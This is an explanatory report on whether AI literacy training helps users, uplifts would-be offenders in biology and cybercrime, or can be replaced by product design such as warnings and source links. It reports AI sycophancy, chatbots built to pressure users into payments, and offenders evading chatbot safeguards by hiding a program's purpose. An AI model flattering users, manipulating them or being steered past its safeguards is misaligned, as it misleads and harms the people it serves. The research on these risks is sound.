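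The trained students' advantage may have shrunk because other students caught up, perhaps helped by better versions of ChatGPT, rather than because the trained students forgot what they had learned. Few students now need a course to start using AI. In a 2026 survey cited by *AI literacy over tool design* (2026), 88% of students used AI in their learning, and in Gallegos's control group 95% used at least one general AI tool to study. Training that works mainly by getting people to try AI adds little when most of them already use it.

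In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students at Texas A&M University spend three days learning about language models, either with the free version of ChatGPT or with other resources. ChatGPT raised exam scores on average, but the gains went mainly to students who rated themselves as good at getting useful answers from AI and checking them. Students who rated themselves low gained little or did worse. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who would benefit.

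That evidence is weaker than it sounds, for the same reasons that self-rated literacy is hard to trust. The subject of the course is also a problem, because students who are good at using language models may find it easier to learn about them. Anand and Idan recommend short training in these skills but did not test it. They did give some beginners a map of the topics to study, which made the results less uneven. The consulting firm Analysis Group has started a randomized trial in which employees review research literature with AI, comparing those who get training for the task with those who don't.

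Some skills, such as giving a chatbot the relevant facts, should keep their value longer than prompting techniques. A chatbot can ask for missing details, but it can't supply facts that only the user knows, such as which symptom came first or what a client really wants. The French school workshop taught a similar skill by having pupils practice judging and revising prompts.

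## Does AI education help people who intend harm?

AI education may help some people who intend harm, but most of what they gain from AI seems to come from the models themselves. No published trial appears to have measured how much education adds to that gain. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which beginners tried biology tasks with and without AI, and from what is known about how offenders learned to use AI.

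### The model, the skill and the course

A swindler's scheme might have a 2% chance of working without AI, 5% if he uses a chatbot clumsily, and 6% if he uses it well. The chatbot then adds three percentage points and his skill adds one. A public course is responsible for that one point only if he would not have learned the skill elsewhere. If three in four people like him would have learned it from videos or by trial and error, teaching all of them raises their average chance of success by a quarter of a point.

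Most research on harmful uplift measures the three points. That figure matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a model. A decision about AI literacy depends on the quarter of a point, because the model will be available whether or not schools teach anyone to use it.

### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that has both medical and harmful uses. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked without human guidance in four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could search the internet. About half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally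 screen for dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI ranges from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

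AI users tended to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of AI users than of the others reached the step. On the task of growing cells, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others (p = .059). A pooled analysis of all the tasks, designed after the results were in, gave an estimated average improvement of about 1.4-fold, again with a wide interval (0.74 to 2.62).

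Before random assignment, everyone took a four-hour introduction to language models. It covered prompting, working with images and documents, and ways to reduce made-up answers, much as a general AI literacy course might. Because everyone took the lesson, the trial can't show its effect.

The trial does suggest a rough upper limit on how much the lesson helped, though. A lesson on chatbots is of little use to people who then can't use one, so the gap between the groups reflects the combined effect of the model and the lesson. If access to the model alone wouldn't have made untrained people do worse, the lesson can't have added more than the whole gap. But untrained people sometimes do worse with AI than without it, as the Boston consultants did, so that assumption may not hold. The size of the gap is also very uncertain.

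Hong and colleagues checked whether people with more experience of language models benefited more from access to them. They found no significant difference (p = .12), but the trial was too small to rule out a sizable difference. They could also test this only on the cell-growing task. Heavy users of the models weren't significantly more successful than light users either. The researchers still think more training might have helped, because beginners struggled to get accurate answers and may not have recognized wrong ones.

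### Would the result be the same today?

Many of those wrong answers came from models that companies have since replaced. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis had counted 56 AI users as choosing the right materials for one task, but only 29 of them had worked from a plan that could have succeeded. The notebooks showed that many had requested the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Before this review, a lack of hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle, because only 12 of the 56 finished the task.

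The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Those 29 may already have been more capable than the others, so a better plan might not have raised the others' success rate to 41%. Even so, bad advice seems to have been a larger part of the problem than the first analysis suggested.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. The older models also performed much worse on poorly written prompts. A repeat of the trial could well show more uplift from the model but less from a lesson in prompting.

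### Beginners at a screen

AI made a much larger difference when the work involved no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. AI raised their accuracy a little more than threefold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

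On a virology troubleshooting test, beginners with AI scored 27.7%, while experts with only the internet scored 22.2%. But models working alone often did better than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, while beginners with AI scored 25.3%.

Better use of AI could close that gap, which makes this the strongest evidence that user skill matters. But a beginner could also have closed much of it without taking a course, by copying the question into the best model and submitting its answer. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A lesson like the Estonian one, which made students reject more of ChatGPT's right answers, might have lowered these scores.

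The study's design didn't include any lessons on using AI. Some participants had experience writing prompts or evaluating models, but the main comparison is between people with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much that experience helped.

On one problem, everyone received the most important research paper before starting, and people with AI scored no better (53%) than people without it (58%). Some of the uplift on other problems may therefore have come from finding information faster, and someone who already has the right document would gain less.

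The study also reports that 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. That figure would include people who never met a safeguard or never mentioned one, so it doesn't show that nine in ten got past one. An AI program helped sort participants' comments, and the resulting figures look noisy, since 22% of people in the condition without AI were marked as having met an AI refusal. Still, if most beginners needed no special tricks, it matters less that ordinary courses don't teach them.

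### How do cybercriminals learn to use AI?

Attackers can get much of the skill they need by downloading software. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports on a statement that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 24 November. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. Developers wrote these programs for authorized security tests, but criminals pair them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

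According to Martin, the agency considers these programs faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers working without them. But the programs exploit no new kinds of weakness, and the agency doesn't think they offer anything a typical attacker couldn't already get. They are also easy to detect for now, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency has seen.

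Martin's report doesn't cover how the attackers learned to do this. AI courses are an unlikely cause, because the rise began abruptly in September and public education spreads more gradually. The arrival of new tools fits the timing much better. An attacker still has to find the software and get it running, but the software writes the prompts.

Technical knowledge still helps with harder attacks. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, linked the growing risk from undiscovered flaws to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". He presumably means knowledge of software security, which takes far longer to learn than a general AI course lasts.

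One phishing experiment suggests that the person using the AI may add very little. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who got personalized emails written by AI without human help, 54% clicked a link. The rate was also 54% for personalized emails by human experts, 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and improved, and 12% for a generic phishing email. With only about 25 people in each group, a moderate benefit from the human help could easily have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely.

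### Offenders with little training

In 2024, a Tokyo court convicted a 25-year-old man of creating a computer virus with the help of generative AI. He had no IT background, according to Japanese press reports, and had pieced the program together from several chatbots' answers while hiding its purpose. He seems to have worked out this approach himself. Police knew of no damage from the program.

Anthropic described a more successful offender in its August 2025 threat report. This person used Claude, the company's chatbot, to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have made the important parts work without Claude. If so, this is a clear case of uplift from a model. We can learn little from it about teaching, because a company usually can't tell from someone's chats where they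 learned to write their prompts.

Company reports also cover only part of the problem. In a summary of a year of Anthropic's misuse data, the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched. The known cases could therefore make offenders look less skilled than they are. The firm also reports that the use of AI to improve phishing emails fell by 8.6%, and suggests that attackers were moving on to more serious uses. That may be right, but they could also have switched to another company's chatbot to write the emails.

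### Sexual deepfakes at school

Some of the most common harmful uses of AI take almost no skill. In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to turn ordinary photos of more than 20 local girls into fake nude images, and shared them. Users of such an app only have to upload a photo. They have no prompt to improve or answer to check, so a lesson on chatbots would hardly have made the boys better at making these images.

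Thorn, an American child-protection organization, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 6% said that someone had made deepfake nudes of them, and 2% said they had made them of someone else. The 2% figure is probably too low, since people are reluctant to admit to this. Those who did admit it said they found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media.

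AI education seems more likely to reduce this harm than to increase it. Some pupils may not realize how badly the images affect the victim, or that making them can be a crime. The court in the Almendralejo case put 15 children on probation for a year and ordered them to attend classes on gender equality and the responsible use of technology. It is unclear whether such classes prevent offending, and it would be worth testing them with pupils who haven't offended.

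### Does teaching people to hack make them offend?

Criminologists have studied how young hackers start, but there seems to be no good experiment on whether courses in computing or ethical hacking (breaking into systems with the owner's permission) make students more likely to commit crimes. A course with more applicants than places could admit people by lottery, and researchers could compare the later criminal records of those admitted and those turned away. The study would need a very large number of applicants, because few people are ever convicted of hacking.

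In *Pathways into Cyber Crime* (2017), Britain's National Crime Agency reported that many offenders had begun on websites for cheating at video games and moved on to hacking forums, where they found cheap tools with step-by-step tutorials. This supports the view that offenders teach themselves. But the agency interviewed only a few offenders, and it left out people who visited the same forums and did nothing illegal.

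The agency also tried a very small public education campaign. From December 2017 to June 2018, it bought search ads aimed at young people looking for services that knock websites offline for a fee. The ads told them that using these services was illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. Something else in Britain could have caused the difference, but the result suggests that telling people about the law can reduce offending.

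### The case for worrying, and the reply

People can worry about mass AI education while accepting that very few students mean harm, because a course for millions will still reach some who do. It can help them without mentioning crime, since the same general skills serve honest and dishonest aims.

The usual reply is that people with a strong motive will teach themselves, and that general courses leave out the specialized knowledge they need. This argument is persuasive for determined attackers, but less so for people who would commit fraud if it were easy and wouldn't spend a month learning how. Such people may be far more numerous than determined attackers, though they are also the most likely to choose a tool that takes no skill, as the boys in Almendralejo did.

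General courses should therefore matter most for crimes that reward a moderate amount of skill, committed by people who are only moderately motivated. Fraud with a chatbot is a plausible example. How much they matter can be written as a formula:

Extra harmful successes = N × m × s × Δp

N is the number of people taught, and m is the share of them with a particular harmful aim. Of those, s is the share who would not have learned the same skills anyway, and Δp is how much the skills raise their chance of success. Here are three invented examples, each for a course that reaches a million people:

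| | Sexual deepfake with an app | Fraud with a chatbot | Attack that kills a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with this aim (m) | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Number with this aim (N × m) | 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Would not have learned anyway (s) | 1% | 20% | 10% |
| Rise in chance of success (Δp) | 1 point | 5 points | 0.1 point |
| Extra harmful successes | 2 | 10 | 0.00001 |

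Doubling any of the four terms doubles the result. The share with harmful aims varies most from one harm to another, by a factor of 200,000 in this table, so it has the largest effect on how often each harm occurs. The two sides of the argument disagree about s and Δp, though they could accept the same value for this share.

In the fraud column, a worried critic might put s at 80% and Δp at 10 points, which gives 80 extra successes. A defender of the courses might put them at 5% and 1 point, which gives 0.5. For a basic course, s probably matters most, because it is likely to be small and to shrink as more people learn AI by themselves. If nearly everyone who would misuse a course's lessons already knows them, the course can add little harm.

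The formula leaves out two things that could change the answer. The first is that a course might change people's aims. If it dissuaded 1% of the 20,000 would-be deepfake makers, that would be 200 people deterred, compared with two extra successes. A course that made misuse look exciting could have the opposite effect.

The number of victims per offender also matters. If a million people take the course and one in 10,000 avoids a fraud because of it, there are 100 fewer victims. That outweighs the harm from 10 more successful swindlers if each has one victim, but not if each has 20. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed and scale of attacks more than it changes what attackers want, so the number of victims per offender may well grow.

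### Rare but very large harms

In the last column of the table, the course has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an extra attack. If that attack would kill a million people, the course adds an average of 10 deaths for every million people taught. On average, then, it adds as many deaths as frauds, even though the attack will almost certainly never happen.

We can't tell from experience whether numbers like these are right. If 100 million people took the course, there would still be a 99.9% chance of no extra attack, so we would learn almost nothing from years without a disaster. Trials can't settle it either. To reliably detect a rise in the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group, and Hong and colleagues had about 77.

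The estimate therefore depends on a judgment about how hard such an attack is. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because they think the simplest route to biological harm requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, good advice from a model could raise an attacker's chances by more than the table assumes. But a general course would add to the danger only by helping the attacker get that advice from the model.

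This makes withholding AI education a weak defense even against the largest harms. With s at 10%, canceling the course would leave nine out of ten potential attackers as skilled as before and deprive everyone else of the benefits. Safeguards built into the model and checks on who can buy dangerous materials also apply to people who taught themselves. Safeguards in the model can fail, and people who run a downloaded copy may be able to remove them, so the checks on materials would matter even if nobody taught the public about AI.

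## Which kinds of teaching and product design improve checking most?

Links to sources have some of the strongest evidence among the measures researchers have tried on chatbot users, because they can lead people to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Lessons about one weakness of chatbots have changed how people deal with chatbots, but have not clearly helped people catch more errors. Warnings seem to help mainly with errors people can see once they look. These results come from separate trials with different tasks, so they support only a rough ranking.

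### Lessons about one weakness

The role-playing lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, called LLMimic, raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy and also seems to have made them harder to persuade. In about 15 minutes, players work through three stages of a language model's training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate good answers to questions, and choose between two acceptable answers according to a scoring system. They also write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals and personal details. The control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

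Each of the 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or steered them toward certain hotels. LLMimic players had 42% lower odds of giving in. In the control group, 32% of people paid the chatbot that sought money for no particular cause, and 42% lower odds would reduce that to about 22%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds, so the true effect could be very small.

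Players also gave in less often to the charity and hotel chatbots, so they may have learned resistance more than judgment. Those who did pay showed hints of better judgment. On average, they gave the charity more than payers in the control group did ($72, compared with $63) and gave the dubious chatbot less ($43, compared with $61). Those averages come from small groups, and everyone knew the payments were simulated. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasted.

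The material on persuasion is a more likely explanation for the players' greater resistance than distrust of AI or literacy scores. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, and literacy scores didn't predict who gave in. If the material on persuasion made the difference, a course that raised the same scores without it might not have protected anyone.

Koyuturk and colleagues designed their lesson to counter sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Users may find these errors especially hard to notice because the mistakes are their own. The 60 participants, who had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by their importance for survival in an imagined emergency. They then discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final one. On average, about two of the six items a participant first chose were wrong, meaning they were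 not among the experts' six. Each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.25 more wrong items in GPT-4o's advice.

All participants watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 people learned five general tips for writing prompts, and 32 learned five tips against sycophancy, such as leaving out their own assumptions, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. Compared with the general tips, the targeted ones cut the odds that GPT-4o would repeat a wrong item at the same rank the user had given it by 74%. But GPT-4o repeated about as many wrong items overall, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. The drop may also partly be regression to the mean, since the targeted group's chats had shown more agreement on the order of wrong items before the lesson.

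Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a model may repeat a user's items just because they are already in the conversation. If so, asking it to be critical won't fully solve the problem. A user could ask in a fresh chat before giving any opinion, and a company could build a product that does this automatically.

Other kinds of teaching have had mixed results too. Operators who practiced with a failing machine later checked it more, and the repeated classroom sessions in Bihar improved judgment for months. But interactive security lessons made little difference to what employees clicked.

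### Why some warnings work

A warning takes only a few seconds to read, far less time than a lesson. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a warning on 131 people who sorted 216 images with help from an AI, after doing the task alone in an earlier session. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others sorted pictures into real and AI-generated. The AI's advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then became wrong more often than right, and later recovered.

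All participants heard that the AI was very good but could make errors. About half also heard that its errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves. This group accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% for the others, and 85% of the right advice, compared with 86%. The extra message barely reduced overreliance, and people who heard it gained slightly less from right advice.

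Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success in three experiments with 616 people. Participants diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about 10 of them, all with the same mix of cells. They then judged more samples without it. This table shows how often they misjudged the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

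| Experiment | What people heard about the AI | Errors with its advice | Errors afterward, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | It can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | It can reduce human error | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | It can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
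| 3 | It can reduce human error | 35% | 24% |

The clearest result of Vicente and Matute's first experiment is that people told an AI was "20% wrong" did better than people told nothing about its accuracy, though the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. Vicente and Matute also conclude that companies should state how often an AI is wrong, not how often it is right. People told the error rate did do better on average than people told the accuracy rate, but that difference was far from statistically significant (p = .997).

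The same general warning helped a lot in the second experiment but hardly at all in the third. Across the two experiments, warned people made errors on about 24% of these samples while they had the advice, compared with about 32% for unwarned people. The best guess is therefore that the warning helps modestly. Vicente and Matute also think the warning in the third experiment kept people from picking up the AI's mistakes and repeating them later. That is plausible, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly in the later phase.

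The warnings did no visible harm, because people did equally well with or without them on the samples that the AI got right. But the task was so easy that people had little reason to doubt correct advice. Those who worked without the AI misjudged only 4% of the samples that it would have gotten wrong.

This probably explains much of the difference from Peters and Scharlau's results. Working alone, their participants told the two kinds of image apart with an average d′ of 0.95, or about 68% correct for someone who doesn't favor either answer. The AI was right about 80% of the time over the whole session, so overruling it on a hunch was likely to reduce accuracy. By contrast, people who took a second look at the tissue samples could usually see the AI's error.

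The comparison groups also differed. Peters and Scharlau told all participants that the AI could make mistakes, so their study measured the added effect of urging caution. Vicente and Matute told their comparison groups nothing about errors. A company could reasonably conclude that it should tell users the AI can make mistakes but needn't urge them to be skeptical.

### Answering before the AI does

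Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's advice, usually by having them commit to an answer first so that any disagreement alerts them to a possible error. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a required pause interrupts a hasty judgment.

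In a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing functions reduced overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from this work that they do so more reliably than explanations of the AI's advice, at least for single decisions. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In that experiment, three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

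The main drawback is effort. Suppose a user has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, would get 70% of them right alone, and consults an AI that gets 95% right. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she will disagree with it 320 times. The AI will be wrong in 35 of those cases and right in the other 285. She could catch 35 of its 50 errors, but only by answering every question herself and then working through 320 disagreements, most of which she should concede. That might be worthwhile for a doctor reading scans, but few people would do it to plan a vacation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* also notes that users tend to find the most effective forcing measures frustrating or cumbersome.

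People who answer a question before seeing AI advice can still follow bad advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from the law school admission test, then see GPT-4o's advice and answer again. The advice was wrong half the time. Accuracy rose from 36% to 46%, but it would have reached 62% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or GPT-4o had it. Everyone answered first, so the experiment doesn't show how much answering first helped.

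### Showing doubt

Bo and colleagues were mainly testing three ways of presenting the advice, which they compared with GPT-4o's ordinary answers:

- A line under each answer told people to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- Red and pink highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- GPT-4o argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out which one it meant.

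Only the line of text helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice, and it did so on the logic questions but not when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. The highlighting and the unstated answers tended to make people rely less on both good and bad advice, and the unstated answers also took people much longer to process. None of the three significantly improved accuracy.

The line of text may have worked better than Peters and Scharlau's instruction because it appeared with every answer. But each person saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes.

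The highlighting shows how hard it is to communicate doubt. A model can give a word a low probability because it is uncertain about the fact or because several other words would have worked as well. Participants learned that the colors meant uncertainty but not how the researchers had measured it. Someone who took every red word for a doubtful fact would have checked many words that were red only because other wordings were possible.

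An accurate percentage for the whole answer may not be the best way to teach people about uncertainty, even though it would be easier to read. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compared 300 people who saw an AI's overcautious probabilities, corrected probabilities from the same AI, or only its verdicts. The overcautious probabilities improved people's own calibration, which is how well their confidence matches how often they are right. That could be useful if people tend to be overconfident, but it is different from catching an AI's errors.

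### Linking to sources

Source links do better because they give people a way to find out whether an answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was right half the time. Some answers included an explanation, some included three links, and some had both or neither. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates:

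| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Links | 68.2% | 73.4% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so d′ starts below zero. Without help, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. Links raised d′ by about half a point and barely changed the threshold, c. Explanations mostly raised c, so people trusted both right and wrong answers more.

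Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, so the second and fourth rows are the most realistic comparison. In that comparison, links reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by about 6 percentage points, but people still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers.

When links were available, people opened one only about a quarter of the time. For answers without an explanation, links added about 30 seconds to the time people spent on wrong answers and 11 seconds to the time they spent on right ones. This was a good use of time because most of it went to the answers that needed checking. But when the AI was wrong, links also made people more confident in their final answers, most of which were wrong too.

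The links in this trial were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they tended to contradict the wrong answers. But a chatbot that repeats an error from a web page may link to that page, and a user who checks the link will find the same error there.

Checking also has to be easier than doing the task from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when this was true. Some explanations make errors easy to spot. In Kim and colleagues' trial, one wrong answer put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself like this. A short lesson could teach people to look for such contradictions, even in subjects they don't know.

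Most research on overreliance uses questions with one right answer, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out. But someone who asks a chatbot to draft a report may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and miss what the draft leaves out. It is unclear how much a link or a warning would help in such cases.

### Should design replace training?

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes three approaches to reducing overreliance. Developers can train models to express doubt and to flatter users less. Product designers can state a system's limits, add an extra click before an important decision, or remove features that make a chatbot seem human, such as typing indicators. Teachers can explain what models do badly, perhaps through games or plain summaries of test results.

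There is a strong case for putting nearly all the effort into models and products. A change to a product reaches every user, including those who would never take a course, and it is present when they make a decision, like the email warnings that worked much better than phishing training. Companies can also fix some problems that users would otherwise have to work around. Koyuturk and colleagues' students had to learn to keep their opinions out of their prompts, and GPT-4o still repeated their errors. A less sycophantic model would help even people who have never heard of sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues add that education may bring diminishing returns when a product's design encourages overreliance.

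The main reply is that companies make these choices, and users may not like the safest ones. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people who rate a model's answers often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are right. A company that adds doubt and delay could lose customers to one that doesn't. This commercial pressure makes the more annoying measures, including some of the most effective, less likely to appear in a popular chatbot unless a regulator or a large customer insists. It still leaves room for some improvements, since Kim and colleagues' participants rated answers with links as more useful.

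Large customers choosing a chatbot, such as school districts and hospitals, can demand working source links or a setting that makes staff give their own answer before seeing the chatbot's. This requires only a few well-informed buyers. Public knowledge would matter more for making such features a legal requirement, but there is little evidence that AI courses lead people to ask for them.

Users also need some knowledge to benefit from good design. Highlighting a word does little for users who don't know what the color measures, and a link can't help them catch an error if they don't open it. This supports brief, specific instruction, which a product could provide itself, but not necessarily a general course. Five minutes of practice in opening a link and comparing the source with the answer might raise the share of people who do so. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving everyone the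 links and a random half the practice.

Product design can also help people who are already trained. In one trial, cues about the reliability of each recommendation improved the scores of doctors who had taken AI training. The trial included no untrained doctors, so we don't know whether the cues would have helped them as much.
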